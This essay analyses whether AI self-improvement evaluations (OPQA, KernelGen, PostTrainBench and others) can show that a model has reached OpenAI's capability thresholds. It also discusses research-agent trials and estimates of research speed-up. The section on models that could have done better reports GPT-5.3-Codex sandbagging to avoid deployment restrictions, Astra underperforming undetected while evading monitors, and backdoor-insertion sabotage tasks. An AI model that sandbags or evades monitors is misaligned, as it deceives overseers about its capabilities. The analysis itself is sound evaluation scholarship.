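OpenAI chose the OPQA problems for the delay they caused, so the set contains none of the bugs that an engineer fixes in twenty minutes. A model that could fix 95% of everyday bugs but only 5% of bottlenecks would score 5% on OPQA and still save its users a lot of time. The Debugging Evaluation is closer to everyday work, but it too includes only problems that took a researcher hours or longer.

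Both tests also start after a person has done part of the work. Someone at OpenAI had already noticed a problem and decided it was worth investigating. With SmolLM3, noticing the problem was arguably the harder part. If nobody had compared SmolLM3 with the previous model, the problem would have made it worse without causing a delay. Of the problems in the two tests, only the six audits clearly test the ability to notice that something is wrong.

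Each OPQA problem also has a known cause, even if the files in the container don't always reveal it. In research, however, an idea may fail because the experiment has a bug or because the idea is wrong, so the researcher has to decide whether to keep looking for a fault, redesign the experiment or give up. A model can skip this decision if the task makes clear that there is a cause to find.

Finally, neither test covers the choice of a research question. Owen's interviewees described this work as brief but crucial to a project's productivity. One of them stressed that automation could have a much larger or smaller effect than the hours of work it saves would suggest.

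Five of the eight interviewees suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become when they use AI tools. This measure would include both help with small bugs and the time people lose checking wrong answers. It would provide less evidence about whether a model could do the work alone.

### OpenAI's other tests

The table lists OpenAI's other self-improvement tests, the parts of the work each one covers, and what the test-makers decide before the agent starts. The last four have been part of OpenAI's set since July 2026.

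| Test | Parts of the work | Decided in advance | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench (formerly OpenAI PRs) | writing code | the change to make and the hidden tests | close to saturation by July 2026 |
| PaperBench | writing code, running experiments | the question, the method and the results to reproduce | not in the set used since July 2026 |
| KernelGen 1P | writing code and making it faster | the hardware, the baseline and the tests | Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol perform strongly |
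| NanoGPT | improving a small training run | the baseline, the target and one GPU | Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol |
| PostTrainBench Lite | designing and running experiments, using intermediate results | the base model, the benchmark and a five-hour limit | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 |
| MLE-Bench Revised | building and training predictive models | the data and the measure of success | closer to saturation than the original |

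A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on an AI chip. In KernelGen 1P, the agent must write a correct kernel for OpenAI's own hardware and make it faster than a baseline. OpenAI says the task includes debugging and rules out tricks such as moving the calculation off the chip or faking the benchmark. The agent doesn't have to work out which operation is worth speeding up. The smaller GPT-6 Sol did worse on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, as it did on the Debugging Evaluation.

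NanoGPT gives the agent a working program that trains a small language model. The agent has to reach a target level of performance in less training time. Its score is

(t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline,

where t_baseline is the original training time and t_trial is the agent's. Negative scores count as zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would cut an hour of training to less than 17 minutes. Gains become harder to see near the top of this scale, because halving the training time again would add only 14 points.

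OpenAI acknowledges that the model trained in NanoGPT is so small that a good score doesn't show an agent could plan a training run for a leading model, reduce the risks beforehand and keep the run going. Some OPQA problems had affected the outcome of a large training run, so OPQA may have been the only test in the series with direct evidence from such runs. None of the tests that OpenAI kept clearly replaces it. None of Owen's interviewees had a concrete suggestion for testing the organisation of large training runs, though two of them stressed its importance.

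PostTrainBench Lite covers the widest range of research work. The agent gets a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, and has to improve its score on a benchmark. It must choose the training data and method, run the training and use the intermediate results to decide what to try next. SmolLM3 is one of three base models, and there are four benchmarks, which makes 12 tasks. The reward is

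(S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. S_trial is the score of the agent's model, S_base that of the base model, and S_instruct that of an existing version trained to follow instructions. If the base model scores 20%, the instruction-tuned version 70% and the agent's model 45%, the reward is 25/50, or 0.5. A model that acts as judge gives zero to any attempt that cheats, for example by training on the test questions.

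OpenAI's comments on this test are more about judgment than coding. In July it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra often settled on a narrow set of strategies and did not reliably design complete training recipes for different base models and goals. At higher reasoning effort, models sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation, which OpenAI calls a poor research decision that also hurts performance.

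MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems in the style of data-science competitions. OpenAI replaced easy or uninformative tasks from the original with newer ones, such as a 2025 contest to predict how cells behave. Agents may submit up to three solutions and see how well each performs on the hidden data. OpenAI ranks the model's solution against a set of strong solutions, generated beforehand by software that spends extra computation on each problem. The score therefore compares the model's solution with other AI-generated solutions, not with human competitors' solutions.

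In all six tests, the agent starts with a goal that someone else has chosen and an agreed way to tell whether it has succeeded. Tests outside OpenAI share this limitation. METR says the tasks in RE-Bench, its set of research-engineering problems, are smaller than real ones, with clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops.

### A research question without a target score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on what these benchmarks leave out. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because the paper isn't public yet, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

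One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such models can become less accurate without warning when new data differs from the examples they are given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects a harmful change before anyone knows the correct answers.

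Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to GPUs and the web. It could delegate work to other agents and have AI tools review its drafts.

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent on the TabPFN project traced the problem to a missing system directory. Later, a check on a second model seemed to reverse the project's main finding, and the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The only technical obstacle the agents could not overcome was a bug in the agent software, which the researchers patched.

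The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. They liked the literature reviews and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing.

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The agent also proposed a simpler detector in the paper, which scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones (guessing would score 0.5).

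The agent on the personality project planned to spend 42 hours exploring different methods but settled on one after five hours. It dropped its most ambitious claim when an early test found no effect. A later comparison with a rival method also overturned its new main finding.

Both agents had plenty of warning. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and each ended in a "Weak Reject". The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human reviewers later considered most serious, such as hand-picked test cases, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

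This resembles the "tunnel vision" that Jiang and colleagues saw in debugging agents, but it is harder to correct. After an agent restores a missing directory, it can check whether the machine starts. A research paper gives no such clear signal, and an extra caveat can look like progress. An agent can therefore diagnose technical faults well and still judge a failing project badly, as the TabPFN agent did.

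The exact cause is less certain. Some of the study's coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or an inability to let go of an early idea. The setup may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing.

A further run suggests that the problem was not specific to Claude or its software. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, a clear improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had too little left to test its best one properly. It also failed to make a novel contribution.

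### How far two rejected papers can take us

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. If we treat them as a random sample, two failures in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 84%, by the exact method used for the OPQA scores. The agents' logs are better evidence than the verdicts, because the same mistakes recur in them across projects and models.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and add that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews so that others can check them. Blind reviewers might have been more lenient, but with scores this low, I doubt they would have accepted either paper.

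The standard was also high, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions. A laboratory can use many results that would never make a good conference paper. The original authors had spent months on their projects and used far more GPU time than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues argue that extra time would not have helped much, since the agents left so much of their budget unused. That is a reasonable inference about these agents, but newer models might use the time better. The study did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic had deliberately limited the AI research abilities of its strongest model, Fable 5.

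Kirgis and colleagues also say they do not know how much of a leading laboratory's work depends on open-ended research, as these two projects did, and how much consists of improving well-defined measures. They cite a project in which agents beat the human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task much like NanoGPT. If most progress comes from work of that kind, KernelGen 1P and NanoGPT are more representative of the job than either shadow evaluation, and diagnosis matters because faults interrupt the work. But if progress depends on knowing when to abandon an idea, a model could solve every sound problem in OPQA and still be unable to lead a research project.

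## Does a low score show that a model cannot do a research engineer's job?

A low score alone does not show that a model cannot do a research engineer's job, because no engineer's score has been published to compare it with. OpenAI was probably right to conclude that GPT-5 fell short of High capability in AI self-improvement, but other evidence supported that conclusion better than the score did.

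### What counts as High or Critical

The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was in force when OpenAI published the OPQA scores.

| Level | What the model does | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | meet its High standard for security controls |
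| Critical, early sign | works as a superhuman research scientist | halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Critical, late sign | produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, for several months running | the same |

Either sign is enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. In its example of a faster pace, that step would take four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

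OpenAI's system cards shorten the High threshold to the equivalent of a performant mid-career research engineer. This changes the meaning slightly, because the framework describes the model's effect on other people's work, while the cards describe the model's own ability. A model that wrote good code for every researcher but could never trace a difficult fault might have the impact of an assistant without being able to replace one. Conversely, a model that could do the whole job but cost too much to give to everyone would meet the cards' version of the threshold but not the framework's. OPQA measures ability, so it is more relevant to the cards' version.

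OpenAI has talked about revising the framework since August 2026, when it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. Two weeks later, it still used the version 2 definition of Critical to assess Astra's hacking ability. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before a training run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. None of these announcements gives new self-improvement thresholds, and OpenAI had apparently published no new version of the framework by early December.

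A larger change may come from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, which proposes industry-wide capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it can do a particular job.

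Wrongly rating a model below High in self-improvement would have changed few safeguards while OPQA was in use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company already treated the GPT-5 series as High in biology, and that rating brings the same security requirement. The High rating in self-improvement matters more as a warning. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical, and missing the warning would leave less time for that work.

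### From a test score to "rule out"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold and advises the company's leadership, which can accept or reject the advice. A committee of the board oversees the decision. o3 and o4-mini were the first models to go through this process under version 2, and OpenAI reported that neither reached High in any category.

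OpenAI's wording for GPT-5.3-Codex is stronger. OpenAI says its self-improvement results "indicate we can rule out High". Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. High means being as capable as a performant mid-career research engineer.
2. An engineer that capable would do well on these tests.
3. The model does badly on them.
4. Therefore the model has not reached High.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that a research engineer would do well on OPQA, and no published evidence supports that. OpenAI's choice of problems even counts against the assumption, because its own teams had solved none of the 20 after a day. Those teams presumably included engineers of about the level OpenAI has in mind, so a model as good as those engineers could score close to zero if given the equivalent of a day's work.

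How much we can infer from a low score depends on what an engineer would have scored. Suppose a model attempts each of the 20 problems once and solves at most one. The table gives the chance that a model at the engineer's level would score that low, if each problem is an independent draw.

| Share of such problems an engineer would solve | Chance of solving at most one of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 50,000 |
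| 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 74% |

OpenAI's argument is overwhelming if engineers would solve half the problems, but weak if they would solve one in ten. In the second case, someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is at High, and who expects a model below High to solve 3% of such problems, should still put the chance of High at about 10% after seeing the low score.

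An engineer could plausibly score one in ten. That would happen if half the problems were unsolvable under test conditions and the engineer solved a fifth of the rest. But engineers new to a problem might do much better than the original team did on its first day. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which row of the table applies.

OpenAI's biology tests show that a raw percentage can mislead. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the median expert scores only 22.1% on a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions. A model that scored 25% would look poor without that baseline, but it would be ahead of the median expert. On another test, about fixing laboratory protocols, the median score of 19 PhD scientists was 42%, and every model in the comparison scored lower. OpenAI can fairly say that the models trail experts on this test because it has experts' scores to compare them with.

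OpenAI is also more cautious in biology about results that could hide a model's ability. When it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, it counts refusals to answer biology questions as successes, so that they don't make the model look less capable. An unsolvable problem hides ability in much the same way. If five of the OPQA problems were unsolvable and OpenAI had counted them as successes, GPT-5.3-Codex's score would have risen from 5.8% to about 31%. That figure is an upper bound rather than a fair estimate, but a company needs an upper bound to rule out a capability.

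### Can the other tests carry the argument?

OpenAI could reply that it judged each model on a set of tests, and for some models this is a good reply. GPT-5 took several other self-improvement tests, which are unlikely to have the same faults as OPQA. The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI had dropped OPQA, so OpenAI's statement that none of them reaches High does not depend on OPQA.

The reply is much weaker for GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI reports only one other test in that section of the card, Monorepo-Bench. The model performed about as well on that test as GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking. This supports a different argument, that a model no better than its predecessors can't be High if they weren't. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI having classified the predecessors correctly.

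Whether more tests make the decision safer depends on how OpenAI combines the results. Suppose a model at High has a 90% chance of passing each of five tests, independently. If OpenAI cleared every model that failed any test, it would wrongly clear 41% of such models. If it cleared only models that failed all five, it would almost never miss a model at High, but it would raise many more false alarms. OpenAI has not published its rule for combining the self-improvement results.

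OpenAI does explain its reasoning for cybersecurity in the same card. It looked at past attacks that caused severe harm and found that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a passing threshold. Failing a test therefore suggests that the model lacks a skill that all of those attacks required. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model's capability was High, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule that out.

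To use OPQA in the same way, OpenAI would have to show that every performant mid-career research engineer can explain day-long bottlenecks from stored files alone. That is hard to believe, since an engineer can be good at the job and still sometimes have to hand a problem to someone else.

### Models that could have done better

A score may also understate a model's ability because the prompt leaves out something the model needs, the model runs out of time or tokens, or the model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging).

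Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex on hacking challenges, tried to avoid the first two problems. It gave the model up to 1,000 turns per challenge and made it continue when it gave up or asked for hints. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did anything similar on OPQA.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, OpenAI later found that the model could underperform undetected. Neither finding is evidence that a model sandbagged on OPQA. But under OpenAI's own framework, where sandbagging is a concern, testers should overcome it or use a conservative upper bound on the score.

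Apollo's results also suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex is not far below an engineer at every kind of work. The model failed about 94% of its attempts at OPQA, but it substantially outperformed expert machine-learning practitioners on a set of short tasks in which Apollo instructed it to sabotage another model through further training, for example by inserting a backdoor. It averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Counting only the best of ten attempts raises the score, and the tasks were much simpler than real research. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability.

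### Would a high score be enough?

A high score on OPQA would be stronger evidence than a low one because it has fewer possible explanations. Good engineers, weak engineers, models that underperform on purpose and models with a missing log file can all fail these problems. A model that solved 15 of the 20 from stored files would have solved problems that OpenAI's own teams couldn't solve in a day with far more information.

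A high score would not prove that the model had reached OpenAI's High capability threshold. The model might have seen the answers if OpenAI had trained it on internal code or discussions. It might also be excellent at diagnosing problems but choose bad experiments, like the agents whose papers Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. OpenAI calls success on all three of its cybersecurity tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If it applied its cybersecurity policy to self-improvement, it would still treat a model with a high score as High, as a precaution.

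The framework's actual definition concerns the model's impact, so evidence about whether a model meets it would have to come from the laboratory's daily work. Some is available in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), which reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Measured in days alone, that sounds like more than one assistant per researcher. Yet five days earlier, OpenAI had released Astra with a debugging result below its indicative threshold for High.

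The two statements needn't conflict. Agents may do work that would take a person three days but that a researcher would have skipped, or that someone then has to check and redo. A count of days doesn't measure the results that make an engineer worth having. But the figure does show why a low score on hard problems isn't enough to determine a model's impact.

### What outsiders concluded

In August 2025, METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster. That threshold is much higher than OpenAI's bar for High, and higher even than the fivefold speed-up in its definition of Critical, so the judgment alone doesn't show that GPT-5 was below High. METR's time-horizon measurement is more useful. GPT-5 failed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, so it was clearly not a substitute for an engineer who works on projects lasting days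 or weeks. This is better evidence than GPT-5's 2% on OPQA, because METR's scale is based on how long people take to do the tasks.

The same method gave less help with a later model. In June 2026, METR did not consider its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

Other outsiders have criticised the thresholds and the process. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold is too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how long "several months" is. Anthropic used a twofold speed-up where OpenAI uses a fivefold one, according to the essay. The High threshold is similarly hard to measure, because OpenAI can't rerun its research with and without giving everyone an extra engineer and compare the results with 2024.

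The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies itself. Self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 card with no external evaluators. The criticism applies to OPQA too, because OpenAI writes the secret test, grades it, interprets the result and decides what follows, so outsiders cannot catch a mistake such as an unsolvable problem. OpenAI did find that mistake itself, but only after using the scores in a series of releases.

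The essay's remedy is to halt development when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. Two months of full-time work is roughly 150 times GPT-5's time horizon. Independent measurement would be a clear improvement, but someone would first have to build tasks that take skilled people months, and then pay people to do them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the High threshold for self-improvement is not too high and that models below it aren't frightening in this category. This reassurance applies only to models that really are below the threshold, so it is more important to detect reliably when a model has reached it.

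OpenAI has since agreed to give more outsiders access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the other three will also work mainly on how models behave and whether safeguards catch problems. None of the assessments ITPro describes tests whether a model has reached High in self-improvement.

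## How much could AI speed up research if hard bottlenecks stay unsolved?

AI could make research several times faster without solving a hard bottleneck, but the time people spend on those bottlenecks would limit the total speed-up. If bottlenecks take up a fifth of a project's time, the project can run at most five times as fast, however quickly AI does everything else.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on AI's role in their own research. Agents do a large and growing share of the work, but none of the figures measures how much faster research as a whole has become.

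### Deriving the limit

Suppose a project would take 100 days without AI, 20 of them spent on hard bottlenecks. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast but can't solve any of the bottlenecks, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Computer engineers use the same calculation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

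Let b be the share of project time that goes to bottlenecks, p the share of that time that models can take over, and s the factor by which AI speeds up all the work it can do. People still need b(1 − p) of the original time for the unsolved bottlenecks, and everything else shrinks by a factor of s. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / (b(1 − p) + (1 − b(1 − p)) / s).

The table shows the result for s = 10. The second and third values of p are based on the best OPQA score and Astra's 78% on the Debugging Evaluation. The values of b and s are invented because nobody has published real ones.

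| Share of time on bottlenecks (b) | p = 0 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

A model that takes over 8% of the bottleneck time hardly changes the total. Making AI faster at the rest of the work also soon stops helping much. With b = 0.2 and p = 0.08, increasing s from 10 to 100 raises the speed-up only from 3.8 to 5.2, and no value of s can raise it above about 5.4.

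Bottlenecks also become a larger part of the job as everything else gets faster. They took up 20 of the original 100 days and now take up 20 of the remaining 28. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

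### Why a test score can't simply replace p

A test score measures the share of problems a model solves, so it can differ from p, which is a share of time. Suppose a project has eight bottlenecks that take a day each and two that take 16 days each, or 40 days in all. A model that solves the eight short ones has solved 80% of the problems but saved people only 8 of the 40 days, or 20% of the time. With b = 0.2 and s = 10, the speed-up is then 4.1, whereas using the 80% score as p would give 7.4. Real test scores probably also overstate the speed-up, since GPT-5.5 did worse on longer bugs.

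OPQA scores may also underestimate p, because some of the problems were unsolvable and the model apparently couldn't run experiments. An agent working alongside OpenAI's engineers could ask questions and test its ideas.

Waiting for computers can matter as much as bottlenecks. Suppose that 30 of the 100 days go to training runs that AI can't shorten, 20 to bottlenecks and 50 to other work. With s = 10, the speed-up is 1.9 for p = 0.08 and 2.4 for p = 0.78. Solving most of the bottlenecks then makes research only about 30% faster, whereas it nearly doubled the speed in the table. OpenAI also says that computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

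The formula describes one project whose steps happen in sequence. If the engineers can switch to a second project while the first is stuck, the laboratory loses less time than the delay lasts.

AI could also prevent some bottlenecks. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) estimates that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website. If AI review also prevented a third of research bottlenecks, the example project would lose 13.3 days to them instead of 20 and would run 4.7 times as fast, even if AI solved none of the rest. That is a bigger gain than solving 8% of them. But the bugs that take down a website may be easier to spot than those that spoil a training run, and Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so there is more new code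 that could contain bugs.

### When a low solve rate pays

An engineer may still gain by asking a model that usually fails. Suppose a bottleneck would take the engineer another eight hours to solve, and the model has an 8.33% chance of finding the cause. The expected saving is 8 × 0.0833 hours, or 40 minutes, so asking the model is worthwhile if checking its answer takes less time than that. If five engineers are waiting for the same fix, a correct answer saves 40 hours of labour, and the expected saving rises to 3 hours 20 minutes.

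This leaves out wrong answers that look right. Let q be the chance that the diagnosis is correct, V the time a correct one saves, c the time it takes to read an answer, f the share of wrong answers convincing enough to follow up, and d the time lost on each of those. The expected gain from one attempt is

qV − c − (1 − q)fd.

Suppose that q = 8.33%, V = 8 hours, reading an answer takes ten minutes, and a quarter of the wrong answers are convincing enough to waste two hours each. The engineer then gains 40 − 10 − 27.5 = 2.5 minutes on average. If each convincing mistake wastes three hours, the engineer loses about 11 minutes on average. With q = 78%, the gain is about six hours in either case.

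At low solve rates, then, whether a model is worth using depends largely on how much harm its wrong answers do. In Jiang and colleagues' small repair trial, a second agent did worse with a poor diagnosis than with none, which suggests that the harm is real. A model can reduce it by citing evidence that an engineer can check quickly, such as the first log line that differs from a healthy run.

### Many attempts at once

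Laboratories can run many agents on the same problem. If each attempt had an independent 8.33% chance of finding the cause, six attempts would find it 41% of the time and twenty would find it 82% of the time.

However, attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the benefit of repeated attempts depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. GPT-5.2-Codex's score probably reflects ten successes in 120 attempts. If it solved ten problems once each, it would find the right cause for half of the bottlenecks given six attempts at each, but only for a tenth of them if all ten successes came from two problems.

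An engineer also has to pick out the right answer. Following up every convincing answer would save about 15 minutes per bottleneck in the first case and lose about three hours in the second, using the earlier time figures, with two hours lost on each convincing mistake. The real loss would be smaller, because several attempts may give the same wrong answer, which needs checking only once, and the engineer can stop after finding the right one.

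Parallel attempts are much more useful if agents can test their own answers. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced them and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. By that estimate, the problem could have been hard enough for OPQA. But Anthropic chose the example and doesn't say how many similar incidents Claude failed to solve.

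### What OpenAI measures in its own research

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run. Engineers used Codex to find bugs in the text it supplied to the model and to work out why the system rarely reused stored results (a low cache hit rate).

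OPQA tests this kind of diagnosis, yet GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 5.8% on it. The two results are compatible, because a model can save time on dozens of ordinary faults and still fail on the few that delay a project for a day. But OpenAI's launch post is weak evidence of a speed-up, because it lists only tasks that went well and doesn't measure the time saved.

According to OpenAI's September account of research acceleration, by mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. OpenAI's figure of about three agent workdays per human workday measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a wrong answer still counts as a full workday.

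OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' real tasks, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people intervened at least once in over half of the successes. In October, OpenAI put the success rate on such tasks at about 35%. If people still intervened in over half of the successes, agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks without help.

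An intervention may be a one-line hint or an hour's work. OpenAI doesn't say how long the interventions took, but their length affects s. If a researcher spends an hour steering an agent through a task that would take the researcher six hours alone, the agent can make that researcher at most six times as productive on it, even if the agent finishes in minutes.

The evidence closest to debugging is anecdotal. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI says it knows of no shift to another channel run by people. Agents have apparently taken over many of the questions that a colleague could have answered, but this is little evidence that they can solve a bottleneck that stumps the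 whole team for a day.

Researchers were also running more experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents alone don't explain the increase.

### What Anthropic measures

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

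Some of the extra output is work that wouldn't have been done without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. People had long put off this sort of cleanup, so the fixes didn't bring any research project forward by four years.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Epoch AI's automation scale, which the measure uses, "leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. One level down, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at one of these two levels, and none of the measured areas has reached the top level, where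 AI works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

The 26% is a share of work, not a speed-up. If it were also a share of time, and Claude did that part ten times as fast while everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.3 times as fast. If the next 64% were also done twice as fast and the last 10% didn't change, research would be 2.2 times as fast. These speeds are invented too, but they show how AI could take part in nearly all of the work without making research much more than twice as fast.

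Anthropic's safety assessment is also more modest than its staff's estimates. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. The model falls below the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. An essay critical of OpenAI's thresholds describes Anthropic's threshold as a twofold speed-up.

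People's output can rise fourfold while progress rises less than twofold, because progress also depends on computing power and on work that AI doesn't speed up. The fourfold estimate may also be wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. The review covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but the second criticism applies to any argument that treats AI's inability to replace researchers as proof that research isn't accelerating.

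### Would the gains compound?

A laboratory that works 3.8 times as fast makes more progress each year, but its progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a larger one, even as improvements get harder to find.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that it continues with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

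Suppose researchers make their algorithms 1% more efficient, so a model of the same ability needs about 1% less computation to train. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past data that this raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, the better model would add about 1% to research effort. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient. The loop would then barely sustain itself, and progress would accelerate if each point raised productivity by more than 15%.

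They roughly estimate the real gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplied it by an average of the sixteenth root of 4, or about 1.09. An average gain of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise about ninefold.

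Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, but they call the calculation very rough, and different inputs can reverse the answer. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an estimate that covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also list an estimate for the whole training process, a tenfold improvement each year. Using that figure lowers their threshold to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough.

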